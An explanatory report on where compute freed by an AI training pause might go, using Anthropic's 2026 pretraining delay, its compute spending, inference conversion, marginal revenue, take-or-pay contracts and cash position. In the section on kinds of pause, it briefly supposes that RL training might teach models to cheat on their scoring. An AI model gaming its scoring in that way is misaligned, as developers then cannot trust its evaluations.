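# Commercial pressure to move compute freed by an AI training pause into paid inference

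## What a training pause frees and where the chips can go

A training pause is a deliberate halt or delay of training runs, the large computing jobs in which companies build new artificial intelligence models. A company can choose to pause, or a law can require it. The specialised chips that a paused run would have used remain in their data centres, often under contracts lasting years, and somebody has to decide how to use them in the meantime. Freed compute is the chip time that a pause makes available for other work. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing capacity, which people measure in dollars, electrical power or chip-hours. Pausing a run that would have used 100,000 chips for six weeks frees about 100 million chip-hours.

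The question became practical on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. The essay set out principles for legislation along with voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a delay to the training of its next flagship model (Amodei, 2026). Such a delay does not in itself determine what happens to the chips, which an AI company can use in several ways.

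### What the chips do when nothing is paused

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The developer feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the data better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls pretraining the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one that gives a model its foundational capabilities. A pretraining run links thousands of chips, usually at one site, because they have to exchange results constantly.

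In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program. An automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the chip time in this stage goes to producing the attempts.

Producing attempts is a form of inference, or running a trained model to get output. Inference for outside users, whether or not they pay, is called serving or external inference. Researchers inside the company use inference to write code, generate practice data for the next model and run RL training. The chip does much the same work whoever receives the output and whatever they do with it.

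Research compute is the chip time a company spends on training, experiments and this internal use of models. Safety compute is the chip time it spends on alignment research (work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend), safety evaluation and monitoring what models do. Most safety compute is part of research compute, but some is not, such as the chip time for a system that runs alongside serving and scans customers' conversations for misuse.

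These boundaries are harder to apply than to define. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, describes one way around them. An AI company could sell model access to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data or run RL attempts, and then take back the filtered results. The chip time would look like serving but function as research compute. The group also expects regulators to have great trouble telling safety research from capability research, since most projects will probably mix the two.

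### Three kinds of pause

How much compute a pause frees, and for how long, depends on what exactly stops.

The narrowest pause delays a single run. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research went on. Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Such a pause frees the chips that the run would have used, but only until the run starts, which favours uses that a company can drop at short notice. Amodei also warned that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on security did not satisfy him by January, so anyone using the chips in the meantime cannot be sure how long they will have them.

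By the time of the essay, Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following. But a company can move staff and chips independently, and an engineer who switches from pretraining to safeguards may need far fewer chips in the new job.

A wider pause stops one type of training and permits the others. A legislature might forbid large pretraining runs but permit RL training, or a company might stop RL training after finding that it taught models to cheat on their scoring. The freed compute is then available for as long as the pause lasts, since no particular run is due to resume on it. But the permitted types of training also need chips. If only pretraining stops, researchers can use the capacity for longer RL training of existing models, and capabilities keep improving that way. The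 type of training paused also affects how easily the chips can be moved to inference. Chips that were producing RL attempts are already running a model, so switching them to customers' requests should take comparatively little work. A pretraining cluster needs more reconfiguration.

The widest pause stops all training and experiments intended to make models more capable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued for something close to this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), published the day after Amodei's essay. Lifland called for a pause on all AI research and development, as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so although the two men use similar terms, their proposals would free very different amounts of compute.

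In principle, a full stop frees all research compute except the compute used for safety research. The simplest rule that AI Futures Project suggests for enforcing a full stop would require companies to use 100% of their compute for serving customers and leave idle whatever customers didn't use. Auditors could check compliance without judging the purpose of any experiment, but the rule would also prevent companies from doing their own safety research. The group would like a full pause to include a minimum for safety work, but concedes that this would complicate matters because legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities. A full stop frees more compute than any other pause, but the version that is easiest to enforce may also give companies the least choice about how to use it.

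### Five uses for the same chips

Serving models to users is the most readily available use for the freed chips. Anthropic's IPO prospectus says that the company has consistently been short of compute and that customer demand exceeds what it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company in that position already has buyers for any capacity that a pause frees. It can also use the extra capacity to answer faster or to raise limits for free users.

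Safety work can also use large amounts of compute, though not automatically. AI Futures Project distinguishes research agendas that need a lot of compute in advance, to do the science of making a model safe, from those that need it while models are running, to monitor them more thoroughly, for example. The second kind is easier to scale up, because a company can have a monitoring model read more of what its other models write. Research in advance needs people with experiments ready to run, and six weeks is a short time to design new ones.

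A third use for the freed chips is smaller capability experiments, which a delay of one run does not prevent. Researchers test ideas on small models before committing a big run to them. Extra chips let them test more ideas, so the delayed run can start with a better training recipe. This use partly undoes the pause and is hard to see from outside the company.

A company can also lease the capacity to another firm or hand it back to the supplier. AI firms already lease from each other on a very large scale. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for Anthropic to use Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX. Handing chips back is harder because most of Anthropic's large contracts give it no general right to leave. According to Tom's Hardware, even the SpaceX agreement, one of the more flexible, requires 90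 days' notice, which Anthropic cannot give until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The notice period alone is longer than a six-week delay.

Last, the chips can sit idle. No company would plan for this, but some idling is likely in any changeover because chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and describes them as "a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each job to the hardware where it is most productive. But the analyst Patrick Moorhead says in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* that switching between chip platforms remains difficult, and more so for training than for running models. This suggests that a freed pretraining cluster would move to serving more easily than to a training job built for other hardware. Idling also saves very little, because the company still pays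 for the chips and avoids only some of the electricity bill. The investor Ken Griffin, whom Mint quotes on the danger of overcapacity, compares AI chips to airlines because both cost so little to run once somebody has paid for them.

### Who decides, if nobody has decided beforehand

Before a pause, a company could promise a share of the freed compute to safety work, or a law could reserve that share. Otherwise the chips return to the company's general pool, and the choice among the five uses remains open. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it among training, research and serving.

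The freed chips will most likely go to paid inference. Customers are already asking for more than the company can supply, suppliers want payment even when the chips are idle, rivals may still be training, and shareholders look at revenue. Safety researchers inside the company have to argue for their share against all these demands. This is a plausible account of how companies behave under pressure, and the pauses of 2026 allow at least a partial test of it. A simple version of it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic, before the pause, was putting most of its compute into research even while customers waited.

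### The starting point: Anthropic in the first half of 2026

According to Anthropic's prospectus, which is unusually detailed about compute spending, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* also takes the $8.95 billion figure from the filing. Tom's Hardware calculated how that total divides by use.

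| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 | Origin of the dollar figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% | Filing |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% | Filing (cost of revenue) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 7% | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 66% | Estimate |

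Only the total and the cost of revenue come from Anthropic. The outlet estimated the other two amounts, the last by subtracting both kinds of serving from the total. The table mixes "at most" with "at least" because cost of revenue may include some expenses other than compute, which makes it an upper limit on paid serving, and if either serving figure is too high, the true research figure is higher than the one shown. No line shows safety compute separately. It is somewhere in the 66%, with perhaps a little in the serving lines.

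Over the year, Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold, while its spending on paid serving only a little more than doubled and its spending on research and internal use rose about fivefold. Paid serving fell from at most 44% of the compute bill to at most 27%. That would not have happened if Anthropic had always given the next chip to a paying customer. More efficient serving explains part of the shift, but Anthropic also chose each quarter to keep most of its chips on work that would bring in revenue only later, if at all. A training pause removes some of that work, including the use that competed most with serving for chips.

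Shares of spending only approximate shares of chips. Anthropic buys most of its capacity years ahead and adds short-term contracts, which cost more per unit, when demand exceeds supply. Suppose long-term chips cost $1 an hour and short-term chips $2, and a company spends half its budget on each. The short-term half then buys only a third of the chip time. If the accountants charge the expensive chips mainly to serving, serving's share of spending overstates its share of chips. If they charge every use the same average price, the two shares match.

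The gap may have widened since June. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended filing of November 2 that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its total compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter, which was $9.86 billion according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The quarter's total exceeded that of the whole first half of the year. Sacra does not break down spending after June by use, so the first-half split is the best available baseline for a pause that began in November.

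The baseline puts rough limits on what a pause could free. If Anthropic had stopped everything in the research category and given all of that compute to users, paid and free serving together would have had about three times as much compute as before, measured by spending. No actual pause would go so far, because the category includes safety compute and the everyday internal use of Claude. Delaying one run would free much less. Six weeks of the entire research category, at the first-half rate, comes to roughly $1.4 billion of chip time, and a single pretraining run would have taken some part of that. The cost lines don't separate pretraining from the researchers' other work, so it is impossible to tell how large a part.

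## How idle training chips become paid inference, and what they earn

Chips freed by a training pause earn nothing until the company loads a finished model onto them and customers use it. Anthropic has experience with the first step. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic switched chips between training and inference every day at Project Rainier, an Amazon computing complex spread over three US states. Most of the chips ran inference, but Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when the inference workload rose. A company that already works this way can make part of the conversion by leaving those chips on inference in the evening.

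### From a cancelled reservation to a sold answer

The conversion starts in a scheduler, a program that keeps a queue of computing jobs and assigns chips to them by priority. The scheduler reserves a certain number of chips for a large pretraining run between certain dates. When the company postpones the run, the scheduler can give those chips to the next job in the queue. If the run has already begun, engineers first save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the partly trained model, so that they can resume training later.

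The engineers then divide the cluster into much smaller groups. Pretraining uses thousands of chips as one machine, but a finished model needs only enough chips to hold it in memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking up one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Chips with 100 gigabytes of memory would have to work in groups of at least ten, or perhaps sixteen to leave room for the conversations in progress. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, in groups of sixteen, could run 6,250 copies of the model.

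Each group of chips loads the model's parameters from storage, along with code compiled for that type of chip, and engineers check that the new copies behave like those already in service. This may take minutes or hours if the company has already adapted the model to that type of chip, but adapting it from scratch could take up much of a six-week pause.

The copies can now serve customers. A router, a program that spreads requests over the available copies, sends each new request to a group with room for it, unless the customer has reached a usage limit. The model processes the customer's text and generates an answer while a meter counts the tokens, the small units of text that go in and come out. Each group works on many requests at once. A group handling few requests costs almost as much to run as a full one, so the company needs plenty of traffic to make the conversion worthwhile.

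How quickly inference brings in money depends on how the customer pays. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individuals can also pay a fixed monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times. Chip time used for per-token requests brings in revenue immediately. Using it to serve subscribers adds no revenue that month, but it may persuade them to stay or buy a larger plan.

When customers are already waiting for capacity, the company can attract the traffic by raising usage limits. Anthropic did this when it leased the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 AI chips, from SpaceX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to relieve bottlenecks for paying users by raising the limits on its programming tool Claude Code, ending peak-hour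 slowdowns for subscribers and letting software developers send more requests. The lease is useful evidence of how Anthropic uses a large block of extra chips, although Colossus 1 was already better suited to serving than to training.

### What helps and what gets in the way

Colossus 1 contains a mix of chip types, which Tom's Hardware suggests may be why Elon Musk was willing to lease it to a rival. In a pretraining run, the chips exchange results at every step, so the faster ones keep waiting for the slowest. Separate copies of a finished model run independently, so they avoid this delay and need far less networking between groups of chips. A chip failure also takes down only one copy temporarily, instead of interrupting a whole run. A cluster that can handle pretraining can therefore usually handle serving, but many serving clusters would be poor at training.

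Software makes the move easier still. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years investing significantly in the system that lets it treat its different chips as one pool. Its prospectus calls this system a "proprietary orchestration layer". A company with such a system has already adapted its models to several chip types, while one that has always served its models on a single type would have to do that work during the pause.

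The chips that produce RL attempts need the least conversion, since engineers only have to replace the model in training with a released one and connect the chips to the router. The chips that update the model after each round of scoring need the same conversion as a pretraining cluster.

A training cluster is not ideal for serving customers. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its own memory, while pretraining depends more on raw arithmetic and the network. A company that serves customers from a pretraining cluster may therefore get fewer answers per dollar than it would from chips chosen for serving, and it makes little use of the expensive network. But it has to pay for the cluster anyway, so the poorer fit reduces the gain from serving customers without eliminating it.

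Location can also limit which customers freed chips can serve. A company can put a training cluster wherever power is cheap, but inference customers want quick responses, and some need their data to stay in a particular region. When Anthropic announced an expanded agreement with Amazon, it said the deal included more inference capacity in Asia and Europe for its international customers. Freed chips in Indiana cannot serve a European customer whose contract keeps its data in Europe. They can take over American requests, but that frees European capacity only if some of it was handling American traffic.

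Security may slow the move to inference more than hardware does. A training cluster can hold a company's most sensitive unreleased models and research code, and paid inference means accepting requests from outside the company. Engineers have to isolate the machines that will serve customers from the rest of the site before accepting those requests. Better security is one purpose of Anthropic's pause, and a hasty conversion could undermine that goal.

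The company also needs a model it is willing to sell. If it withholds its strongest model over safety concerns, the freed chips can serve only older models, whose users may already have all the capacity they want. The company can then have spare chips even while customers wait for a model it will not release.

Earnings from freed chips also depend on the time of day. At Rainier, Anthropic trained in the evening because customers needed fewer chips then. Pausing a run that would have used only those hours frees capacity when it is hardest to sell. The company can offer a discount for work that customers don't need immediately, such as processing a large archive overnight. Pausing a flagship pretraining run that would have occupied its chips day and night is more valuable because it also frees the busy hours.

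### How many customers are waiting

This effort pays only if customers want more inference than they are getting. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they do, and in an earlier draft it went further, telling investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports. A company selling shares has an interest in describing its market this way, so its customers' experience and its own purchases are better evidence.

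The compute shortage began when Anthropic greatly underestimated its growth. The company usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had prepared to grow up to tenfold in a year, Infobae reported. It instead grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, he said, a pace that roughly triples a business every three months. Amodei linked the shortage to the limits that users were complaining about, apologised for the delays and promised to buy as much capacity as the company could.

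Those limits affected business customers as well as free users, according to Tom's Hardware, which describes message caps, slower service at peak hours and ceilings on Claude Code sessions. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Second Thoughts' account of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three botched attempts to free up capacity that made Claude Code perform worse, in one case for more than a month.

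Limits on subscribers are weaker evidence than they seem. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing for one more request, so they will nearly always want more than the company wants to provide, and many would not pay the metered price for it. When AI companies moved more work to metered billing in 2026, some large customers capped their own use. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Walmart introduced similar caps. Limits that AI companies place on metered customers are stronger evidence, because those customers were prepared to pay for each additional request.

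Anthropic's willingness to buy expensive short-term compute is stronger evidence still. It bought $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter because customers wanted more than its long-term contracts could supply. According to Rijo, that purchase was one of the two main reasons Anthropic gave for going from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. The other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that even without that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic nevertheless told investors to expect more such purchases in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

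Anthropic runs all its work from one pool of chips, so the label "short-term" isn't enough to tell what those chips did. The company could have met the same customer demand by taking chips away from research, but it rented expensive capacity instead and kept its research going. During a training pause, it can serve the same customers more cheaply by using the freed chips in place of its next short-term purchase, even if it makes no additional sales.

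The saving depends on timing. Six weeks is too short for Anthropic to return chips it already rents, such as those from SpaceX, which cost about $3.1 billion a month according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. But it can avoid new purchases. The company already plans to make the same substitution more slowly. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its programme of dedicated data centres, Anthropic Direct, to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as the sites open.

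### Why the next chip earns less than the average chip

The marginal revenue of compute is the extra revenue a company earns by adding one more unit of chip time to serving. It is the figure that matters for freed compute, because other chips already serve the company's existing customers. Average revenue, which is total revenue divided by all the chip time spent on serving, is much easier to calculate but can be badly misleading.

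The two can be close while customers are waiting to buy at the posted price. A metered customer who has reached a limit will pay the normal price for the next request as soon as the company allows it. Once those customers have what they want, the company has to find new buyers, usually by charging less, and a general price cut also reduces what it earns from existing customers.

Suppose a company sells 100 units of chip time at $6 each and has to cut its price by 2% to sell three more. Its revenue goes from $600 to about $606. The three extra units sold for $5.88 each, but they added less than $2 each to revenue, because the other 100 customers now pay less too. Economists write this as

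marginal revenue = price × (1 − 1/e)

where e, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. In the example e is 1.5, and the formula gives a marginal revenue of one third of the price. If e is 1, additional sales add nothing at all to revenue, and below 1 they reduce it.

Other differences between customers widen the gap. A company short of chips will tend to serve its most profitable customers first, which leaves less profitable work for additional chips. Some of the new capacity will go to subscribers on fixed fees or to free users. But if a few large businesses are waiting to expand their use at full price, the next chip could earn more than the average one for a while.

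Anthropic does not publish its marginal revenue, but the change from one quarter to the next gives a rough indication. The table's first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The last column divides the increase in revenue by the increase in compute spending.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Extra revenue per extra compute dollar |
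| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | about $3.00 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | about $1.30 |

Each additional dollar of compute came with about $3 of additional revenue in the second quarter, which raised the average, and about $1.30 in the third, which lowered it. Anthropic said that short-term compute had reduced its revenue per dollar of compute, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

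These figures include research compute, so they do not isolate the return from serving. Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to the number of chips, such as the release of a better model. The fall in the last column may come largely from higher prices for chip time. Anthropic says only that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. If it costs twice as much, and Anthropic bought almost none of it in the second quarter, the $5.0 billion bought as much chip time as $2.5 billion would have under long contracts. At long-contract prices, compute then grew by $1.8 billion instead of $4.3 billion, and each extra dollar's worth again came with about $3 of revenue. On that assumption, chip time was more expensive in the third quarter than in the second, but no less productive.

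A paused pretraining run would probably have used long-contract chips, so the more favourable calculation may be closer to what freed compute can earn. Anthropic's purchases of short-term chips also suggest this. If those chips cost twice as much as long-contract ones, a company that keeps buying them must expect chip time that costs $1 under a long contract to be worth at least $2 to it, through current revenue or retained customers.

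### What six weeks could earn

Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2.07 billion every six weeks. If the delayed run would have taken a quarter of that, which is purely an assumption, a six-week pause frees $0.52 billion of chip time.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue over the same half-year and spent at most $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. That is $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. If the freed chips earned revenue at the same rate, they would bring in about $3.5 billion in six weeks.

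The real figure would almost certainly be lower than $3.5 billion. Paid serving cost about $0.55 billion in an average six weeks of that half-year, so adding $0.52 billion would nearly double it, and Anthropic's customers would have to buy nearly twice as much, at unchanged prices, from the first day of the pause. Its revenue grew by 47% over the whole of the third quarter, when it was buying all the extra capacity it could. The estimate also assumes that every chip moves immediately and that paying customers get all of the capacity. The $2.38 billion is an upper limit, so the true average may be somewhat above $6.84, but that correction is too small to offset the others.

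If the marginal return is $2.28 per dollar, one third of the average, the total falls to about $1.2 billion. That fraction is also an assumption, though it matches an elasticity of 1.5, and $2.28 is not far from the $2 that Anthropic's short-term purchases would imply if those chips cost double.

| Use of the $0.52 billion of freed chip time | Value over six weeks |
| --- | --- |
| All sold at the average return | $3.5 billion in revenue |
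| Divided between paid and free users as in the first half, with paid use earning the average | $2.8 billion in revenue |
| All sold at a third of the average return | $1.2 billion in revenue |
| The same, with two of the six weeks lost to changing over and back | $0.8 billion in revenue |
| Used in place of new short-term chips costing twice as much | $1.0 billion saved |

Every line changes in proportion to the assumed size of the run. If pretraining would have taken 10% of the company's compute instead of 25%, the upper bound falls to $1.4 billion and the estimate at a third of the average falls to just under $0.5 billion. Using third-quarter spending would raise the results, because 25% of six weeks' compute would then cost $1.1 billion, but some of the increase reflects more expensive chips rather than more of them.

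Most of this revenue would be profit, because Anthropic has already committed to pay for the chips. The main additional costs are fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, some marketing and a little more electricity. Partner fees and marketing come to about 19 cents per dollar of sales, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. Deducting them from $1.2 billion leaves a little under $1 billion, close to what Anthropic would save by avoiding short-term purchases at double the price. Either amount is larger than its operating loss for the third quarter, even with the assumptions set well below the average return.

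### When the pull disappears

A company may keep chips on research even when serving would earn a high return, because research is also valuable to it. Anthropic kept most of its compute on research while customers waited, presumably because it expected more from better models later than from extra sales immediately. A pause weakens that reason for the chips reserved for the delayed run, because the run cannot produce a better model during the pause. Serving then only has to be worth more than the next most valuable use of those chips, which might still be research, particularly if the marginal revenue of compute has fallen.

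It could fall because customers already have enough. The supply of chips was due to grow during Anthropic's pause even without the freed compute. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's minimum payments to Microsoft begin in November and that it expects the full SpaceX capacity in December. New chips on that scale could meet the waiting demand by themselves. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation, which would explain why revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter. Hindustan Times reports that companies of all kinds are watching their AI spending more closely and limiting what their engineers can use.

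Falling prices can have the same effect before demand runs out. Price reductions and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Higher usage added about ten times that much, so prices had not fallen far enough to remove the incentive. Efficiency improvements also leave less of the queue for freed chips, because existing chips can serve more of it. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, a model it released in September, cut the cost of a task for customers by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins. If the chip time per task fell by the same 40%, a chip can earn as much per hour as before only if customers give it about two-thirds more tasks.

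A pause can also reduce demand, because the company keeps selling an ageing model while competitors release newer ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributed the third-quarter slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having become weaker relative to OpenAI's, and expected growth to recover with Opus 5.5. A six-week delay after a successful release is unlikely to reduce demand much. In a year-long pause, the freed compute could earn much less in the last weeks than in the first.

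Just before Anthropic's pause, the available figures still pointed towards using freed chips to serve customers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that the company's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. That doesn't prove that customers would have taken another half-billion dollars' worth of chip time within six weeks. A more direct sign would be whether Anthropic kept buying short-term compute during the pause. If it stopped while it still had freed chips available, it had probably either met the demand or used those chips to replace the purchases.

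## How compute contracts and data-centre debt add to the pressure

Anthropic owes money for most of its chips whether it uses them or not. This kind of contract is called a take-or-pay commitment. Gas suppliers have long used such contracts because they have to build a pipeline before they can sell any gas, and data-centre companies are in a similar position. When an AI company pauses a training run, its bill for chips stays the same.

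### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference in a true-up payment. For example, if it used only $100 billion of Amazon's services, it would owe another $10 billion and get nothing for it. Mint reports that Anthropic can leave the contract only if Amazon materially breaches it. The agreement with Google works the same way. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

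The Amazon contract's ten-year minimum would save Anthropic little money during a short pause because, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic pays for capacity as the supplier makes it available. Six weeks is about 1% of the term, and Anthropic could make up a small shortfall later if the two companies settle only at the end.

An equipment lease is even stricter. Under its leases with Broadcom, a chip designer that helps Google make its AI chips, Anthropic rents specific machines for five years. The rent totals about $161.2 billion before interest, and neither side can cancel except after a default. Anthropic rents buildings and power for the machines under separate contracts.

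SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models, rents chips to Anthropic on looser terms. From early 2027, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Even then, Anthropic will always be committed to paying about three months' rent, or roughly $9 billion at the full rate.

| Supplier | Type of agreement | Amount | Term | If the chips sit idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Take-or-pay minimum | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
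| Google | Take-or-pay minimum | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | Take-or-pay minimum | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Anthropic still owes the minimum |
| Broadcom | Equipment leases | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five years per lease | Anthropic still owes the full rent |
| SpaceX | Cancellable rental | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Anthropic owes rent until its notice expires |

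The Google figure is from Hindustan Times, which took it from an amended filing. The first public filing gave $114.5 billion.

### How much falls due during a pause

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its November 10 filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

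Lower totals still circulate because journalists took them from earlier versions of the prospectus. The $518 billion that Reuters reported in September came from a confidential draft. The first public version, on October 26, left the overall total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. News organisations therefore added up the contracts themselves and got figures as high as $807 billion. An amendment on November 2 put the total at $895.4 billion. This latest total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of planned spending with no fixed dollar amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

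Anthropic could avoid paying some of the $900.9 billion. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the non-cancellable share at 70% of a larger, $630 billion group of contracts. If the same 70% to 80% range holds for the latest total, Anthropic cannot avoid paying roughly $630 billion to $720 billion.

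Spread evenly over the coming year, the $70.7 billion comes to about $8.2 billion every six weeks, nearly 80% more than the roughly $4.6 billion per six weeks that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost in the third quarter. Anthropic owes the $70.7 billion whether the chips train a model, answer customers or sit idle. Payments from November to January are probably below the average, because suppliers are still delivering capacity and payments rise as it arrives.

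The payments grow after the first year. Mint reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due through 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $380 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or an average of $13.5 billion every six weeks. A pause in 2029 would coincide with much larger payments than the 2026 pause did, unless Anthropic negotiates future contracts that allow for a pause.

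### Why a fixed bill does not decide what the chips should do

A company paying $8.2 billion for its chips owes that money however it uses them, so the payment can't be a reason to prefer one use over another. Reasoning that the company has to earn the money back with the chips is the sunk-cost fallacy.

Suppose Anthropic could earn only $0.3 billion by selling the $0.52 billion of chip time assumed earlier for its six-week delay, but values the safety research it could do with that time at $0.4 billion. The $0.3 billion and $0.4 billion figures are invented for this example.

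| Use of the chips | Value to the company | Value minus rent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers at a discount | $0.3 billion | –$0.22 billion |
| Safety research | $0.4 billion | –$0.12 billion |
| Idling | Nothing | –$0.52 billion |
| Handing the chips back, if the contract allows it | Nothing | Nothing, since the rent stops |

Safety research is worth $0.1 billion more than serving at any rent. The contract changes the last row. In this example, a company that could return the chips would do so, because neither use covers the rent. A company with a take-or-pay contract can't, so it should use the chips for anything worth more than the electricity. Fixed payments therefore make both paid inference and safety research more attractive than idling. A safety team can fairly argue that the company has already paid for the chips, so the team's experiments cost only the serving revenue the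 company gives up.

That forgone revenue may still be large. If the company could earn $1.2 billion from the same chips, as in the more cautious estimate for Anthropic, serving would easily be the better financial choice in the example. That advantage would come from the marginal revenue of compute and would not depend on the size of the contract.

A better argument starts from cash. Suppliers want dollars on particular dates, and safety research doesn't produce any dollars by those dates. A company that is running short will value a dollar today at more than a dollar, since the alternative may be borrowing on bad terms, selling shares cheaply or defaulting. Roughly, it will choose serving when

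c × R > V

where R is the cash it would earn from serving after selling costs, V is the value it places on the safety research, and c is how much an extra dollar of cash is worth to it. For a company with plenty of money, c is close to 1. If R is $1 billion and V is $1.2 billion, that company does the research. If tight finances push c up to 1.3, serving is worth $1.3 billion and the same company switches to selling.

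The fixed bill is not in the formula, but it can raise c. Take-or-pay contracts can therefore push a company to move freed compute into paid inference even if its managers understand sunk costs. The strength of this pressure depends on how much cash the company has relative to what it owes.

### Anthropic has the cash for a short pause

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had about $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, as thezvi points out. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had most of it. Tully reports that its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year, of which it spent only $482 million on capital equipment. At the end of September it still had about $132 billion.

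Anthropic then sold shares to the public, and the sale closed on November 20, ten days before Amodei announced the training delay. At closing, Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to suppliers and partners including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These proceeds and the September balance add up to roughly $250 billion.

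With that much cash, Anthropic could pay its compute commitments for about two and a half years with no revenue from customers, even allowing for the larger bills after September 2027. This estimate leaves out staff pay, but it also leaves out revenue from the customers Anthropic would still have. The $1.2 billion it might earn by selling the freed chip time is about a seventh of the $8.2 billion in compute commitments due in an average six weeks, and about half of one percent of its cash. Anthropic may well want that revenue, but its contracts are unlikely to force it to sell more during a six-week pause.

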